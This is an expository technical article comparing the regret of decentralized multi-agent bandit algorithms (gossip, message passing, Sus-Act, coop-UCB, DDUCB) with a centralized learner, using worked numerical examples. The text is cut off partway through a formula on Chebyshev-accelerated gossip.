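# Regret of decentralized multi-agent bandits compared with a centralized learner

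## What exactly is being compared?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner plays one of K options, called arms, in each of T rounds and receives a random reward. Each arm has a fixed average reward that the learner does not know, and after each round the learner sees only the reward from the arm it played. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. The earliest motivation was clinical trials, where Thompson (1933) wanted to decide which treatment to give the next patient. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) lists newer uses, including choosing advertisements for a web page and routing packets through a network.

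In the decentralized version, N agents play the same bandit at the same time, and each can exchange messages only with its neighbours in a network. *Individual Regret in Cooperative Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barnea, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2024) gives the example of a large computing cluster in which every machine must quickly pick a hardware configuration that suits the workload. If the machines pooled their results, they would soon know the best configuration. In a network, however, results from distant machines arrive late, imprecisely, or not at all. The comparison measures how much reward the agents lose because of this, relative to one central learner that makes all their plays and sees all their results.

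### Regret and the price of exploring

Write μₖ for the average reward of arm k, and number the arms so that arm 1 is the best. The gap of arm k is Δₖ = μ₁ − μₖ. If nₖ(T) stands for the number of times the learner plays arm k in T rounds, its regret is

R(T) = T·μ₁ − E[total reward] = Σₖ Δₖ · E[nₖ(T)],

where E denotes the expected value. The sum on the right is the more useful form. It counts the plays of inferior arms and weights each by how much it costs. The comparison is with the arm that is best on average, not with the arm that happened to pay most in a particular run. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prefer it because chance fluctuations in the rewards are of order √T, and a loss that grows only like the logarithm of T would disappear among them.

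A learner that always plays the arm with the best record so far can abandon the best arm after an unlucky start and never return to it, in which case its regret grows in proportion to T. Regret also grows in proportion to T if the learner keeps sampling every arm at a fixed rate, because it never stops playing the worse arms at that rate. To balance exploring and exploiting, a good rule has to keep exploring, but less and less often.

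The upper confidence bound rule, UCB, does this with a single formula. For Gaussian (normally distributed) rewards with variance σ² and a known number of rounds, the learner computes for every arm the index

(average reward of arm k so far) + σ·√(2 ln T / nₖ),

where nₖ is the number of plays of arm k up to now, and plays the arm with the highest index. The square root is a bonus for ignorance. It is large for an arm with few plays and shrinks as the plays accumulate, so the learner picks an arm either because it has paid well or because there is little evidence about it.

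A rough calculation gives the size of the resulting regret. The best arm gets most of the plays, so its bonus is tiny and its index is close to μ₁. The index of an inferior arm k is close to μₖ plus its bonus. The inferior arm therefore has the higher index roughly as long as its bonus exceeds Δₖ, which means until nₖ reaches 2σ² ln T / Δₖ². Each of those plays adds Δₖ to the regret, so the arm contributes about 2σ² ln T / Δₖ in total. Halving the gap quadruples the number of plays needed to rule out the arm and halves the regret from each, so the arm's total contribution doubles.

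Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, made this exact. Once the game is longer than about a hundred rounds, the regret of the rule above is at most

Σₖ [σ²(2 ln T + 4)/Δₖ + Δₖ],

with the sum running over the inferior arms. The first finite-time bound for a UCB rule, which Auer and colleagues published in 2002 for rewards between 0 and 1, had the same shape but a leading constant of 8 where the best possible constant is 1/2. That sixteenfold difference came from the rule's bonus and the proof technique, and it is a reason for caution whenever bounds from different papers stand side by side.

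### The floor under every rule

The logarithm is unavoidable. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that for Gaussian rewards every consistent rule satisfies, as T goes to infinity,

lim inf R(T)/ln T ≥ Σₖ 2σ²/Δₖ.

A rule is consistent if, whatever the average rewards of the arms, its regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T. This condition excludes rules such as "always play arm 1", which has zero regret if arm 1 is the best but regret proportional to T otherwise.

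Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove this for two arms. Their proof considers a learner that rarely plays the inferior arm 2, and compares the true problem with an altered one in which arm 2 is slightly better than arm 1. Only plays of arm 2 provide evidence about which problem the learner faces. For Gaussian rewards, each such play contributes on average about Δ²/(2σ²) units of evidence, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the learner stops playing arm 2 after gathering a little less than ln T units, then in the altered problem, with probability somewhat greater than 1/T, it sees the same kind of data and stays with the wrong arm for nearly all T rounds. A loss of nearly T with that probability makes the expected loss grow like a power of T, which is impossible for a consistent rule. The learner must therefore play arm 2 at least about 2σ² ln T / Δ² times, which matches the rough calculation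 for UCB.

This statement is instance-dependent because it concerns one problem with given gaps. It becomes useless when the gaps are tiny, because 2σ²/Δ goes to infinity as Δ shrinks. No learner can play an arm more than T times, so the true loss cannot exceed TΔ. The minimax regret is the regret on the worst problem for a given T. The worst gaps are of order √(K/T), just small enough to be hard to detect but still large enough to add substantial regret, and they give regret of order √(KT). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report a lower bound of this order and a variant of UCB, called MOSS, that attains it up to a constant factor.

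### N agents on a network

The basic model for many agents is the one that Martínez-Rubio, Kanade and Rebeschini (2018), in *Decentralized Cooperative Stochastic Bandits*, set out. The N agents are the nodes of a connected graph with two-way links. All of them face the same K arms, with the same average rewards, for T rounds. In each round every agent plays an arm and sees its own reward, then sends messages to its neighbours and receives theirs, which it can use from the next round on. The rewards are independent draws. Two agents that play the same arm in the same round therefore obtain two separate pieces of evidence, and they do not get in each other's way. (Models with collisions, in which agents on the same arm forfeit reward, belong with the agents that cannot send messages at all.)

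Martínez-Rubio and colleagues assume that rewards are subgaussian with parameter σ², meaning that large deviations are no more likely than under a normal distribution with that variance. This is a little broader than assuming Gaussian noise. For example, any reward between 0 and 1 satisfies it with σ² = 1/4.

Group regret is the loss of all agents together:

R(T) = N·T·μ₁ − E[total reward of all agents] = Σₖ Δₖ · E[nₖ(T)],

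where nₖ(T) now counts the plays of arm k by the whole network. The individual regret of an agent is the same sum with only that agent's plays in it. The N individual regrets add up to the group regret, so a bound B that holds for every agent gives a bound of N·B for the group.

The reverse conversion, from group to individual regret, is much weaker. A group bound G implies an average of at most G/N per agent, but one badly placed agent could still incur nearly all of G while the others incur almost none. Barnea and colleagues therefore treat individual regret as the harder target, and some algorithms with good group regret have no useful bound for the most remote agent in the network.

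### The central learner and the isolated agents

The centralized benchmark is the regret of the best single learner that makes all NT plays, one after another, and sees each result before the next play. Its Lai–Robbins figure comes from putting NT in the place of T:

Σₖ (2σ²/Δₖ) · ln(NT).

The minimax benchmark is of order √(KNT) for the group, or √(KT/N) per agent. For agents on a network, Barnea and colleagues prove a lower bound on individual minimax regret of order √(KT/N) + √K, where the √K term does not shrink as the number of agents grows.

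The benchmark favors the central learner because agents that play simultaneously cannot react to one another within a round, even if every agent is linked directly to every other. No network can therefore reproduce the central learner's plays exactly.

At the opposite end stand agents that never communicate. Each of them is a single learner with T plays, the Lai–Robbins bound applies to each separately, and the group figure is

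N · Σₖ (2σ²/Δₖ) · ln T.

No consistent rule can do better for agents that learn separately, because each agent must gather its own evidence to rule out the inferior arms, while a central learner gathers it once for everyone. The ratio of the agents' total regret to the central learner's is N · ln T / ln(NT). This is somewhat less than N because the central learner has more plays ahead of it and so needs to be more certain before ruling out an arm.

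Isolation looks less harmful when measured by minimax regret. The total regret of N isolated agents is of order N·√(KT) and the central learner's is of order √(KNT), a ratio of only √N. But these worst cases occur on different problems. The gap between arms that maximizes an isolated agent's regret is √N times as large as the gap that maximizes the central learner's, and at that larger gap the central learner's regret is well below its maximum.

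If N = 100 agents play a two-armed bandit with gap Δ = 0.1 and Gaussian noise of variance σ² = 1/4 for T = 100,000 rounds, they make ten million plays in total, and choosing at random would give an expected regret of 500,000. The leading term of a centralized learner's regret is (2σ²/Δ) ln(NT) = 5 × 16.12, or about 81, which corresponds to about 806 plays of the worse arm, or eight per agent. For an isolated agent, the leading term is (2σ²/Δ) ln T = 5 × 11.51, or about 57.6, which corresponds to about 576 plays of the worse arm. To leading order, a hundred isolated agents therefore have a total regret of about 5,760, which is 71 times that of the centralized learner.

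The Lai–Robbins bound concerns the limit of infinitely many rounds, so these numbers may be inaccurate when the number of rounds is finite. According to *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024), the bound accurately describes the regret of the UCB rule when the smallest Δ/σ is far above √(K ln T / T). Here Δ/σ is 0.2, and the threshold is about 0.002 for the central learner and 0.015 for an isolated agent. Both meet the condition, the central learner by a wider margin.

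Ren and Zhang's finite-time bound is consistent with this, limiting the regret to about 91 for the central learner and 6,770 for the hundred isolated agents. They also show that a slightly smaller bonus improves the guarantee. By their formula, the bounds fall to roughly 59 and 3,890, apart from a correction that vanishes as T grows. The figure of 81 is therefore a reference value for the leading term, not a strict minimum at this horizon. The ratio between isolation and central control hardly changes and is still about 65.

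Without constants, the minimax regret for the same N, K and T is about 4,470 for the central learner and 44,700 for the isolated agents. These figures are much larger than 81 and 5,760 because the smaller ones are for a gap of 0.1, which is easy to detect over so many rounds. The central learner's regret would be highest at a gap near 0.0005.

### How results travel

Where the regret falls between 81 and 5,760 depends on what the agents communicate to each other. The literature uses two methods to spread results beyond an agent's neighbours.

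In message passing, agents forward individual records unchanged. A record in the scheme of Barnea and colleagues contains the round, the agent, the arm and the reward. It moves one link per round, so an agent at distance d receives it after d rounds. The diameter D of a network is the largest number of links on a shortest path between two agents, and at any time every agent holds every record that is at least D rounds old. Delay is the only defect of the information. However, a message may have to carry up to N new records per round, or up to 100 in the example, whereas the whole state of a two-armed bandit fits into four numbers, a total reward and a play count for each arm.

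Gossip keeps the messages at that smaller size. Every agent repeatedly replaces its numbers with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. The weights form the gossip matrix, a table whose rows and columns each sum to one. The column sums keep the network-wide total constant, and the row sums ensure that agents that already agree stay in agreement. If four agents sit on a cycle, one holding a 1 and the others 0, and each gives weight 1/3 to itself and to each neighbour, the values are 1/3, 1/3, 0 and 1/3 after one round, 1/3, 2/9, 2/9 and 2/9 after two, and eventually approach 1/4 everywhere. For a bandit, Martínez-Rubio and colleagues describe running 2K such processes in parallel, two for each arm. One tracks the network's total reward from the arm divided by N, and the other tracks its number of plays divided by N. Dividing the first by the second gives an estimate of the arm's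 average reward. Their own algorithm, DDUCB, refines this scheme. Gossip is imprecise because a recent reward still counts too much close to where it arose and too little far away.

How quickly the imprecision fades depends on the spectral gap ρ, which is one minus the absolute value of the gossip matrix's second-largest eigenvalue. After s rounds of averaging, the disagreement is at most (1 − ρ)ˢ times its initial size. In their survey *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization*, Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat (2017) state that shrinking the disagreement to a fraction ε takes at most on the order of ln(1/ε)/ρ rounds. Mixing is perfect after one round when ρ is 1 and very slow when ρ is near 0.

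The gap depends on the weights as well as the links. A common choice gives each neighbour the weight 1/(δ + 1), where δ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has, and the agent itself the remaining weight. *Dual Averaging for Distributed Optimization* (Duchi, Agarwal and Wainwright, 2010) analyses this choice. For 100 agents, these weights give the following values.

| Network of 100 agents | Diameter D | Spectral gap ρ | Rounds of gossip that guarantee a thousandfold reduction of disagreement |
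|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph (everyone linked to everyone) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square grid, 10 by 10 | 18 | 0.020 | about 350 |
| Cycle | 50 | 0.0013 | about 5,250 |

As networks grow, the diameter stays at 1 for the complete graph but grows like √N for the grid and N for the cycle. The inverse of the spectral gap, which governs the mixing time, stays constant for the complete graph but grows like N for the grid and N² for the cycle. Simple gossip on a large cycle is therefore far slower than forwarding records along it. Duchi and colleagues also point to expanders, networks in which each agent has only a few links but the spectral gap stays above a fixed value at any size.

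Diameter and spectral gap can rank networks differently. In a star, 99 agents are linked only to one hub, so no two agents are more than two links apart. But with the weights above, the star's spectral gap is 0.01, half that of the grid. Nedić and colleagues attribute the slow mixing of stars to the hub, which has so many links that each must have a small weight. A star therefore works well for message passing but poorly for plain gossip.

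### Multiplying or adding

Most of the regret bounds for these networks fit one pattern:

group regret ≤ c · Σₖ (2σ²/Δₖ) · ln(NT) + A,

where the factor c multiplies the leading term, the part that grows with T, and A is an additive term that does not depend on T or grows more slowly. Isolation is an example of multiplication, with c about 71 for the hundred agents above. When c exceeds 1, the distance from the central learner keeps growing for as long as the game lasts. When c equals 1 and A is a fixed sum, the agents pay once for their poor information and from then on lose no more than the central learner does.

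A fixed additive term can still account for most of the regret. In the example, the centralized learner's regret of 81 rises by only 11.5 each time the game becomes ten times longer. An additive term of 1,000 would be twelve times the leading term at 100,000 rounds, and the game would have to be about 10⁸⁰ times longer for the two to be equal. The size of A, and whether it depends on the diameter, the spectral gap or the number of agents, therefore matters about as much in practice as the value of c. The question for each kind of missing information is whether it multiplies the leading term or only adds to it, and how much it adds.

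## What do simultaneous play and delay cost when nothing else is hidden?

Suppose that every agent receives every record complete and correct, and that messages can be as long as necessary. The agents then differ from the central learner only in timing. All N agents choose at the same time, and on most networks they also wait several rounds for results from distant agents.

### A round as a batch

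On a complete network, every agent sees all N results before the next round begins. Martínez-Rubio and colleagues point out that this turns the problem into a batched bandit, in which one learner makes NT plays but must choose them N at a time. Statisticians study batched bandits because of clinical trials, where doctors treat a group of patients and use the outcomes to design the next trial.

In the first batch there are no results to go by, so the agents' choices cannot depend on which arm is best. If someone shuffled the labels of the arms at random, each of the N plays would lose, on average, the mean of the K gaps (counting the best arm's gap as zero). The first round therefore costs (N/K)·Σₖ Δₖ on average over the labellings, and at least that much on one of them. With fewer agents than arms, this is less than the cost of trying every arm once, Σₖ Δₖ, which a consistent rule must also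 pay sooner or later. Martínez-Rubio and colleagues combine the two into an additive term of order

(N/K + 1) · Σₖ Δₖ

in their lower bound on group regret, next to the logarithmic term.

The two terms can overlap, however. The lower bound holds only up to a constant factor, and the first round's plays also supply evidence that a central learner would have had to gather anyway. In the two-armed example with 100 agents and a gap of 0.1, the first round includes about 50 plays of the worse arm and adds about 5 to the regret. Ruling that arm out takes about 806 plays, so hardly any of the 50 are wasted. With 10,000 agents, the first round includes about 5,000 plays of the worse arm, for a regret of 500, while a central learner would need only about 1,040 such plays, for a regret of 104. Above about 1,900 agents, the first round includes more plays of the worse arm than a central learner would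 need. The group's regret then grows in proportion to N, but each agent's share stays at 0.05, the expected regret of a single uninformed play.

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, analyse the later batches too, for two arms. Their learner plays both arms equally often within a batch and runs a statistical test at the end of it. Once the test is conclusive, it plays only the winner. If all batches have the same size, the evidence usually becomes sufficient in the middle of a batch, and the learner has to finish that batch before it can act. It overshoots by at most one batch. For NT plays in T equal batches, their bound on the regret is of order

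ln(NTΔ²)/Δ + NΔ.

They also prove that for any gap Δ there is a problem on which the first batch alone incurs regret of at least NΔ/4. The second term is therefore of the right order, and it does not grow with T.

The number of batches is hardly a constraint for the agents. A learner that could choose the batch sizes would start small, while it knows little, and let them grow. Perchet and colleagues show that such a learner can achieve instance-dependent regret of the best possible order with a number of batches of the order of the logarithm of the total number of plays. For minimax regret, the logarithm of the logarithm is enough. In their simulations with Gaussian rewards, a gap of 0.1 and between 10,000 and 40,000 plays, a learner with five batches had lower regret than UCB2, a variant of UCB that used about fifty. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends the theory to K arms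 with a batched form of successive elimination, whose regret is within logarithmic factors of the best possible, even compared with learners that choose the batch sizes as they go. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2019) also reaches the optimal expected regret with a logarithmic number of batches. The hundred agents of the example make ten million plays, whose logarithm is about 16, in 100,000 batches, but they cannot make the early batches smaller than N.

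### Plays made while results are on their way

Delay works in much the same way. Take a single learner that receives every result d rounds late and otherwise follows the UCB rule, using only the results it has. In the classic analysis for rewards between 0 and 1, about 8 ln T / Δ² results from an inferior arm are enough to rule it out, except by a rare accident. With delay, the learner may have played the arm up to d more times by the moment it sees the last of these results. The total number of plays rises by at most d, and each costs Δ. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, derive the bound

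Σₖ [8 ln T / Δₖ + 3.5 Δₖ] + d · Σₖ Δₖ,

where the sums run over the inferior arms. Without the last term, this is an ordinary bound for UCB without delay.

The same paper contains a construction that works for any bandit rule. The learner keeps a queue of unused results for each arm and runs an ordinary rule, designed for immediate results, inside its program. When the inner rule selects arm k, the learner feeds it the next result from queue k. If that queue is empty, the learner plays arm k in reality, round after round, until a result from it arrives. Surplus results go into the queue for later. All rewards from an arm are independent draws from one distribution, so it makes no difference which play a result came from, and the inner rule runs exactly as it would in a bandit without delay. The learner's real plays of arm k exceed those of the inner rule by at most the largest number of results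 from that arm that were ever missing at once. (When rewards follow no fixed distribution, an old result cannot stand in for a new one, and delay can do more damage.)

Joulani and colleagues had a single learner in mind, but the construction carries over to a network. Let every agent run the same copy of the program on all records that are at least D rounds old, where D is the diameter. All agents hold these records, so all of them make the same choice. Now count the NT plays one after another. When an agent chooses, the results of the last D − 1 rounds are missing, along with those of the other agents in the current round, which makes fewer than ND results in total. Hence

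group regret ≤ (regret of the inner rule over NT plays without delay) + ND · Σₖ Δₖ.

Simultaneous play is the case D = 1. If the inner rule attains the Lai–Robbins constant, the factor c in front of the leading term is 1, and timing increases the agents' regret only through the additive term.

In the two-armed example, Ren and Zhang's bound limits the inner rule's regret to about 91, and each round of delay adds at most N·Δ = 10.

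| Network of 100 agents | Diameter D | Added by simultaneous play and delay, at most | Bound on group regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 1 | 10 | 101 |
| Square grid, 10 by 10 | 18 | 180 | 271 |
| Cycle | 50 | 500 | 591 |
| No communication | – | – | 6,770 |

On the cycle, the delay term does not grow with the horizon, but at this horizon it is more than five times the central learner's regret. A horizon ten times longer would raise the first three bounds by 11.5 each and the last by about 1,150.

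The sum is fixed only because the delay has an upper limit. If delays are random with a finite mean but no maximum, the largest number of missing results grows slowly over the game. Joulani and colleagues bound this number by the mean delay plus terms of order ln T and √(mean delay · ln T).

Delays must also be unrelated to the rewards. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) simulates three arms where good results from the best arm and bad results from the other two arrive 5,000 rounds late. The best arm looked worst early on, so ordinary successive elimination discarded it, and the regret grew in proportion to T. Records that agents forward through a network do not have this problem, because their delay depends on distance, not content.

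### Taking the arms in turn

With many arms, the term d·Σₖ Δₖ becomes large because it allows for d wasted plays of every inferior arm. UCB can waste about that many, so the term is not just a weakness of the proof. The ranking of the arms hardly changes until new results arrive, so UCB can spend d rounds on one arm before finding out that it is poor, then do the same with the next. Lancewicki and colleagues construct a problem on which UCB with a fixed delay d ≥ K has regret of order K·d.

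Successive elimination plays all surviving arms in turn, so their delays overlap. With a delay of d rounds, it needs about Km + d rounds to collect m results from each of K arms, while UCB may need up to K(m + d). Lancewicki and colleagues compared the two in simulations with 20 arms whose average rewards lay between 0.25 and 0.75. UCB had lower regret when results arrived immediately. As the delay grew, UCB's regret rose while elimination's changed little, and elimination had lower regret from a delay of about 200 rounds.

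Barnea and colleagues bring this idea to networks with an algorithm called Sus-Act, short for "successive elimination with suspended act". The agents have to know the diameter D. In round t, each agent does the following:

1. It takes all records from rounds up to t − D and ignores newer ones, including its own.
2. For every surviving arm, it computes the average reward in these records and an interval of ±√(2 ln(3NTK)/n) around it, where n is the number of records for that arm.
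3. It drops every arm whose interval lies entirely below that of another arm.
4. It plays the next surviving arm in a fixed cyclic order.
5. It sends its new record to its neighbours, together with any records that it has not yet forwarded.

Because all agents work from the same records, they compute the same intervals, drop the same arms in the same round and play the same arm at every moment. Each agent's regret is therefore 1/N of the group's, so dividing a bound on the group's regret by N gives a bound for each agent.

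The proof follows one inferior arm until the agents drop it. While the arm survives, its confidence interval overlaps with that of the best arm, so the usable records contain at most about 32 ln(3NTK)/Δ² plays of it. Divided among N agents, these plays give the leading term. The agents may also have played the arm in the most recent D rounds, whose records they do not use yet. If s arms survive at that point, an agent that cycles through them plays this arm at most D/s + 1 times in D rounds.

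The saving comes from adding up D/s over the arms. When the first arm leaves, K arms are still in the cycle, so its share of the waiting time is D/K. The next arm's share is D/(K − 1), and so on down to D/2 for the last inferior arm. If several arms leave together, the later ones have smaller shares than this. The total is therefore below

D/1 + D/2 + … + D/K ≤ D(ln K + 1),

where a learner that wasted D rounds on each arm separately would lose up to DK. Rounding adds up to three plays per arm. With gaps of at most 1, and apart from a constant of 1 for the rare case that an interval misses the true average, the regret of each agent is at most

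Σₖ 32 ln(3NTK)/(NΔₖ) + D(ln K + 1) + 3K.

(Barnea and colleagues print 16 in place of 32, but a factor of two goes missing between two lines of their proof.)

Suppose the cycle of 100 agents, with D = 50, now has 20 arms, 19 of which have a gap of 0.1. Fifty wasted rounds on each inferior arm would make 950 plays and add 95 to each agent's regret. In Sus-Act, the shares 50/20 + 50/19 + … + 50/2 total about 130 plays, which add 13, and rounding adds at most 6. An equal share of the central learner's regret is about 15 per agent. Cycling through the arms thus reduces the regret caused by delay from about six times that share to roughly the same size.

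The leading term of the Sus-Act bound is much less favorable, at about 1,230 per agent in this example. An isolated agent using an optimal rule would lose about 1,090, to leading order. The Sus-Act term is large because the algorithm uses wide intervals and plays good and bad arms equally often until the evidence is decisive, and because the proof doesn't aim for sharp constants. It would be the same with D = 0. The queue construction has the best possible leading term, but delay can add up to 95 to its regret. Lancewicki and colleagues leave open whether a variant of UCB, or another rule that favors the most promising arm, can keep the regret from delay as low as taking arms in turn does.

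A single learner whose results all arrive d rounds late also plays its first d rounds without data. By the same shuffling argument as for the first batch, it must lose d times the mean gap on some labelling of the arms, which is 4.75 in the 20-armed example. Joulani and colleagues had no lower bound for bandits, but Lancewicki and colleagues later proved one that includes half of this amount plus a logarithmic term. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm whose upper bound comes close to this. Delay adds regret equal to the largest number of results missing at once times the mean gap, up to a factor of ln K, even if an adversary sets the delays. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) describes the effect of delay on ordinary bandits as well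 understood. It shows that the effect is also purely additive in linear bandits, where results from one arm are informative about others, provided that the delay does not depend on the reward.

An agent in a network has an advantage over that single learner because it sees its own results at once and its neighbours' results one round later. It sets these results aside until every agent has them only because Sus-Act is designed that way. The diameter appears in the bound because the agents act in unison. Coop-SE, by the same authors, lets agents use each record as soon as it arrives, and its bound does not include the diameter. For agents that do wait, a known and bounded delay adds a fixed amount to the regret but does not change the coefficient of ln T.

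## How close do agents come by averaging with their neighbours?

Gossip needs much shorter messages than forwarding every record, but it gives agents only approximate totals, which are least accurate for the most recent results. In the regret bounds of the early algorithms for fixed networks, this inaccuracy multiplies the leading term. DDUCB, the algorithm of Martínez-Rubio and colleagues, has a bound in which it affects only the additive term, but on a sparse network that term can be larger than the rest of the bound.

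### Why fresh results mislead

The simplest scheme is a running average. In every round each agent averages its reward totals and play counts with its neighbours' and then adds its own new result. If xₜ is the list of all agents' numbers, P the gossip matrix and yₜ the list of new entries, then

xₜ₊₁ = P·xₜ + yₜ.

A result that entered many rounds ago has been multiplied by P many times, so its weight is close to 1/N at every agent. A result that has just entered has weight 1 at the agent that obtained it and weight 0 at every other agent.

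Suppose 100 agents have played an arm 800 times in total and the rewards are well mixed, so that each has weight 0.01 in every agent's estimate. One agent then plays the arm again and adds the new reward with weight 1. The weights in its estimate now sum to 8 + 1 = 9, so the new reward makes up a ninth of the estimate. A weighted average of independent rewards, each with variance σ², has variance σ²·Σw²/(Σw)². Here that is σ²·1.08/81 = σ²/75, the same as for an unweighted average of 75 rewards. But the agent's play counter multiplied by N = 100 is 900, and a UCB bonus computed from 900 plays would be too small by a factor of about 3.5.

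*Gossip-based distributed stochastic bandit algorithms* (Szörényi, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2013) solves this by making agents wait before they use new results. The method is designed for peer-to-peer networks, where each agent can contact any other. In each round, every agent has two randomly chosen partners and replaces its numbers with the average of its partners' numbers. The run is divided into epochs, each twice as long as the one before. Agents collect results during one epoch, let them mix during the next, and use them only after that. Each message contains six numbers per arm.

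To choose an arm, the agents use the ε-greedy rule. With a probability that falls like 1/(Nt), where t is the round, an agent plays a random arm, and otherwise it plays the arm with the best estimate. The amount of exploration follows a fixed schedule, so the lengthening delay does not increase it. The resulting group regret is of order

ln(NT)/d² + N ln N,

where d is a lower bound on the smallest gap, which the agents must know in advance. The second term is the cost of spreading information, and it does not grow with T. It is this small because random contacts mix quickly. The error from imperfect mixing becomes insignificant after about ln N rounds, whereas agents on a fixed cycle need far longer.

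### A wider bonus for badly placed agents

On a fixed network, Landgren, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *On Distributed Cooperative Decision-Making in Multiarmed Bandits*, kept the running average and widened the bonus instead. In their algorithm, coop-UCB, agent j plays the arm with the highest value of

(estimated average reward) + σ·√(2γ ln t · (n̂ + φⱼ)/(N·n̂²)).

Here n̂ is the agent's estimate of how often the network has played the arm, divided by N, and γ is a constant above 1. The number φⱼ measures how poorly the agent's position in the network suits averaging. If φⱼ is zero, as on a complete graph, the bonus is the one a central learner would use after N·n̂ plays. Otherwise the bonus is larger, which compensates for the excessive weight of recent results.

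The leading term of their bound on group regret is

Σₖ (8γσ²/Δₖ)·(1 + φ̄)·ln T,

where φ̄ is the average of φⱼ over the agents. The network therefore multiplies the part that grows with T. Martínez-Rubio and colleagues calculate that on a cycle the factor grows like N².

Suppose the hundred agents of the running example (two arms, a gap of 0.1, noise variance 1/4 and 100,000 rounds) form a cycle, and each gives weight 1/2 to itself and 1/4 to each neighbour. Then φⱼ is about 1,600 for every agent, and the leading term of the bound is at least 369,000, or 64 times what isolated agents with an optimal rule would lose. The additive part brings the bound above 690,000, although agents that chose at random would lose only 500,000. Much of this excess comes from the derivation, which replaces (n̂ + φⱼ)/n̂ with 1 + φⱼ. The original ratio is that large only when the network has played the arm about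 once per agent, and it approaches 1 as plays accumulate.

Martínez-Rubio and colleagues also found an error in the proof. It used an inequality for averages of a fixed number of rewards, but in a bandit this number is random and depends on the rewards themselves, because agents abandon an arm when its results look bad. They showed that a wider bonus, with ln(Nt) in place of ln t and a larger constant, leads to a very similar bound. A corrected version of the paper, *On Distributed Cooperative Decision-Making in Multiarmed Bandits* (2016), contains a new theorem about the estimates and derives from it a regret bound of the same general form.

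φⱼ is also hard to use in practice because it depends on all eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the gossip matrix, so an agent would need to know the entire network to compute it. Landgren, Srivastava and Leonard (2016), in *Distributed Cooperative Decision-Making in Multiarmed Bandits*, add that coop-UCB makes agents with a high φⱼ explore more while better placed agents exploit, which leads to wide differences in regret. Their second algorithm, coop-UCB2, replaces φⱼ with a function f(t) that is the same for every agent and grows more slowly than ln t, so agents need to know only N.

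*Distributed Cooperative Decision Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits* (Landgren, Srivastava and Leonard, 2020) gives a new proof for coop-UCB2 that allows for the random number of plays. As the number of rounds goes to infinity, the leading term is 4γ times the Lai–Robbins figure on any network. The additive term still depends on the network, because it includes, for every agent, the number of rounds until f(t) exceeds φⱼ. With f(t) = √(ln t), the function used in the paper's simulations, this takes e^(φⱼ²) rounds, or 72 billion for φⱼ = 5. On the cycle φⱼ is about 1,600, which makes the additive term too large to be useful.

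The simulations are more encouraging than the bound. In most cases Landgren and colleagues tried, φⱼ correctly predicted which agents would have lower regret, though not when the arms' average rewards were far apart. In their comparison of small networks, the hub of a star did better than any agent in a complete network, but the star as a whole did poorly, which suggests that the outer agents did most of the exploring.

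### Older data, better mixed

DDUCB (decentralized delayed UCB) again makes agents wait before using new results, but on a fixed network and with a constant delay. It relies on the previous section's result that a bounded delay adds only a fixed amount to the regret, so an agent can ignore recent results until gossip has spread them evenly.

The agents divide time into stages of C rounds. Each agent keeps three sets of counters, and each set holds a total reward and a play count for every arm. The first set contains results that are ready for use, the second contains results that are still mixing, and the third contains fresh results from the current stage. After one initial play of each arm, a stage runs as follows:

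1. The agent computes an index for every arm from its ready counters and selects the arm with the highest index.
2. It plays this arm for C rounds and enters the rewards in its fresh counters, which it does not share yet.
3. During the same C rounds, it exchanges the mixing counters with its neighbours and averages them.
4. At the end of the stage, it adds the mixing counters to the ready ones, moves the fresh counters into their place, and starts a new fresh set at zero.

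(After the first stage, the mixed results replace the agent's initial, purely local ones.) The index is

(estimated average reward) + √(8σ² ln s / n),

where n is the estimated number of plays of the arm by the whole network and s is the total number of plays that the ready counters cover. In the printed pseudocode there is a 4 in place of the 8, but the proof needs the 8. A result waits for the rest of its own stage and then for the whole of the next, so the data behind a choice are never more than 2C − 1 rounds out of date. Messages contain 2K numbers, or four in the two-armed example.

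In this basic version, an agent cannot react to anything within a stage. Martínez-Rubio and colleagues recommend that the agent add its own new results to its ready counters at once, with weight 1/N. This small change requires no extra messages and avoids distorting the running average, because a new result has the same weight as an old one.

### Faster mixing

How long a stage must last depends on how quickly gossip works. After r rounds of plain gossip, an initial list of numbers v becomes Pʳv. The disagreement among the agents is a sum of patterns, each of which shrinks by its own factor per round. The slowest pattern shrinks to 1 − ρ times its size each round, where ρ is the spectral gap. On a large cycle, 1 − ρ is very close to 1.

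But the agents have held v, Pv, P²v and so on along the way, and a suitable combination of these lists cancels much of the remaining disagreement. In the earlier example of four agents on a cycle, two rounds of plain gossip turned the starting values 1, 0, 0 and 0 into 1/3, 2/9, 2/9 and 2/9. Multiplying these numbers by 18/17 and subtracting 1/17 of the starting values gives 5/17, 4/17, 4/17 and 4/17. The total is still 1, and the largest distance from the true average of 1/4 falls from 0.083 to 0.044.

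The fractions 18/17 and 1/17 come from the Chebyshev polynomials. Replacing P by a number x turns any such combination into a polynomial in x. This polynomial must equal 1 at x = 1 to preserve the total, and must be small at the other eigenvalues of P to remove disagreement. Those eigenvalues lie between −(1 − ρ) and 1 − ρ. Among polynomials of a given degree that equal 1 at x = 1, the rescaled Chebyshev polynomial has the smallest maximum absolute value on that interval.

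Agents do not have to store the whole history to compute it. If yᵣ is the list after r rounds, then

yᵣ₊₁ = [2wᵣ / ((1 − ρ)·wᵣ₊₁)]·P·yᵣ − [wᵣ₋₁ / wᵣ₊₁]·yᵣ₋₁,

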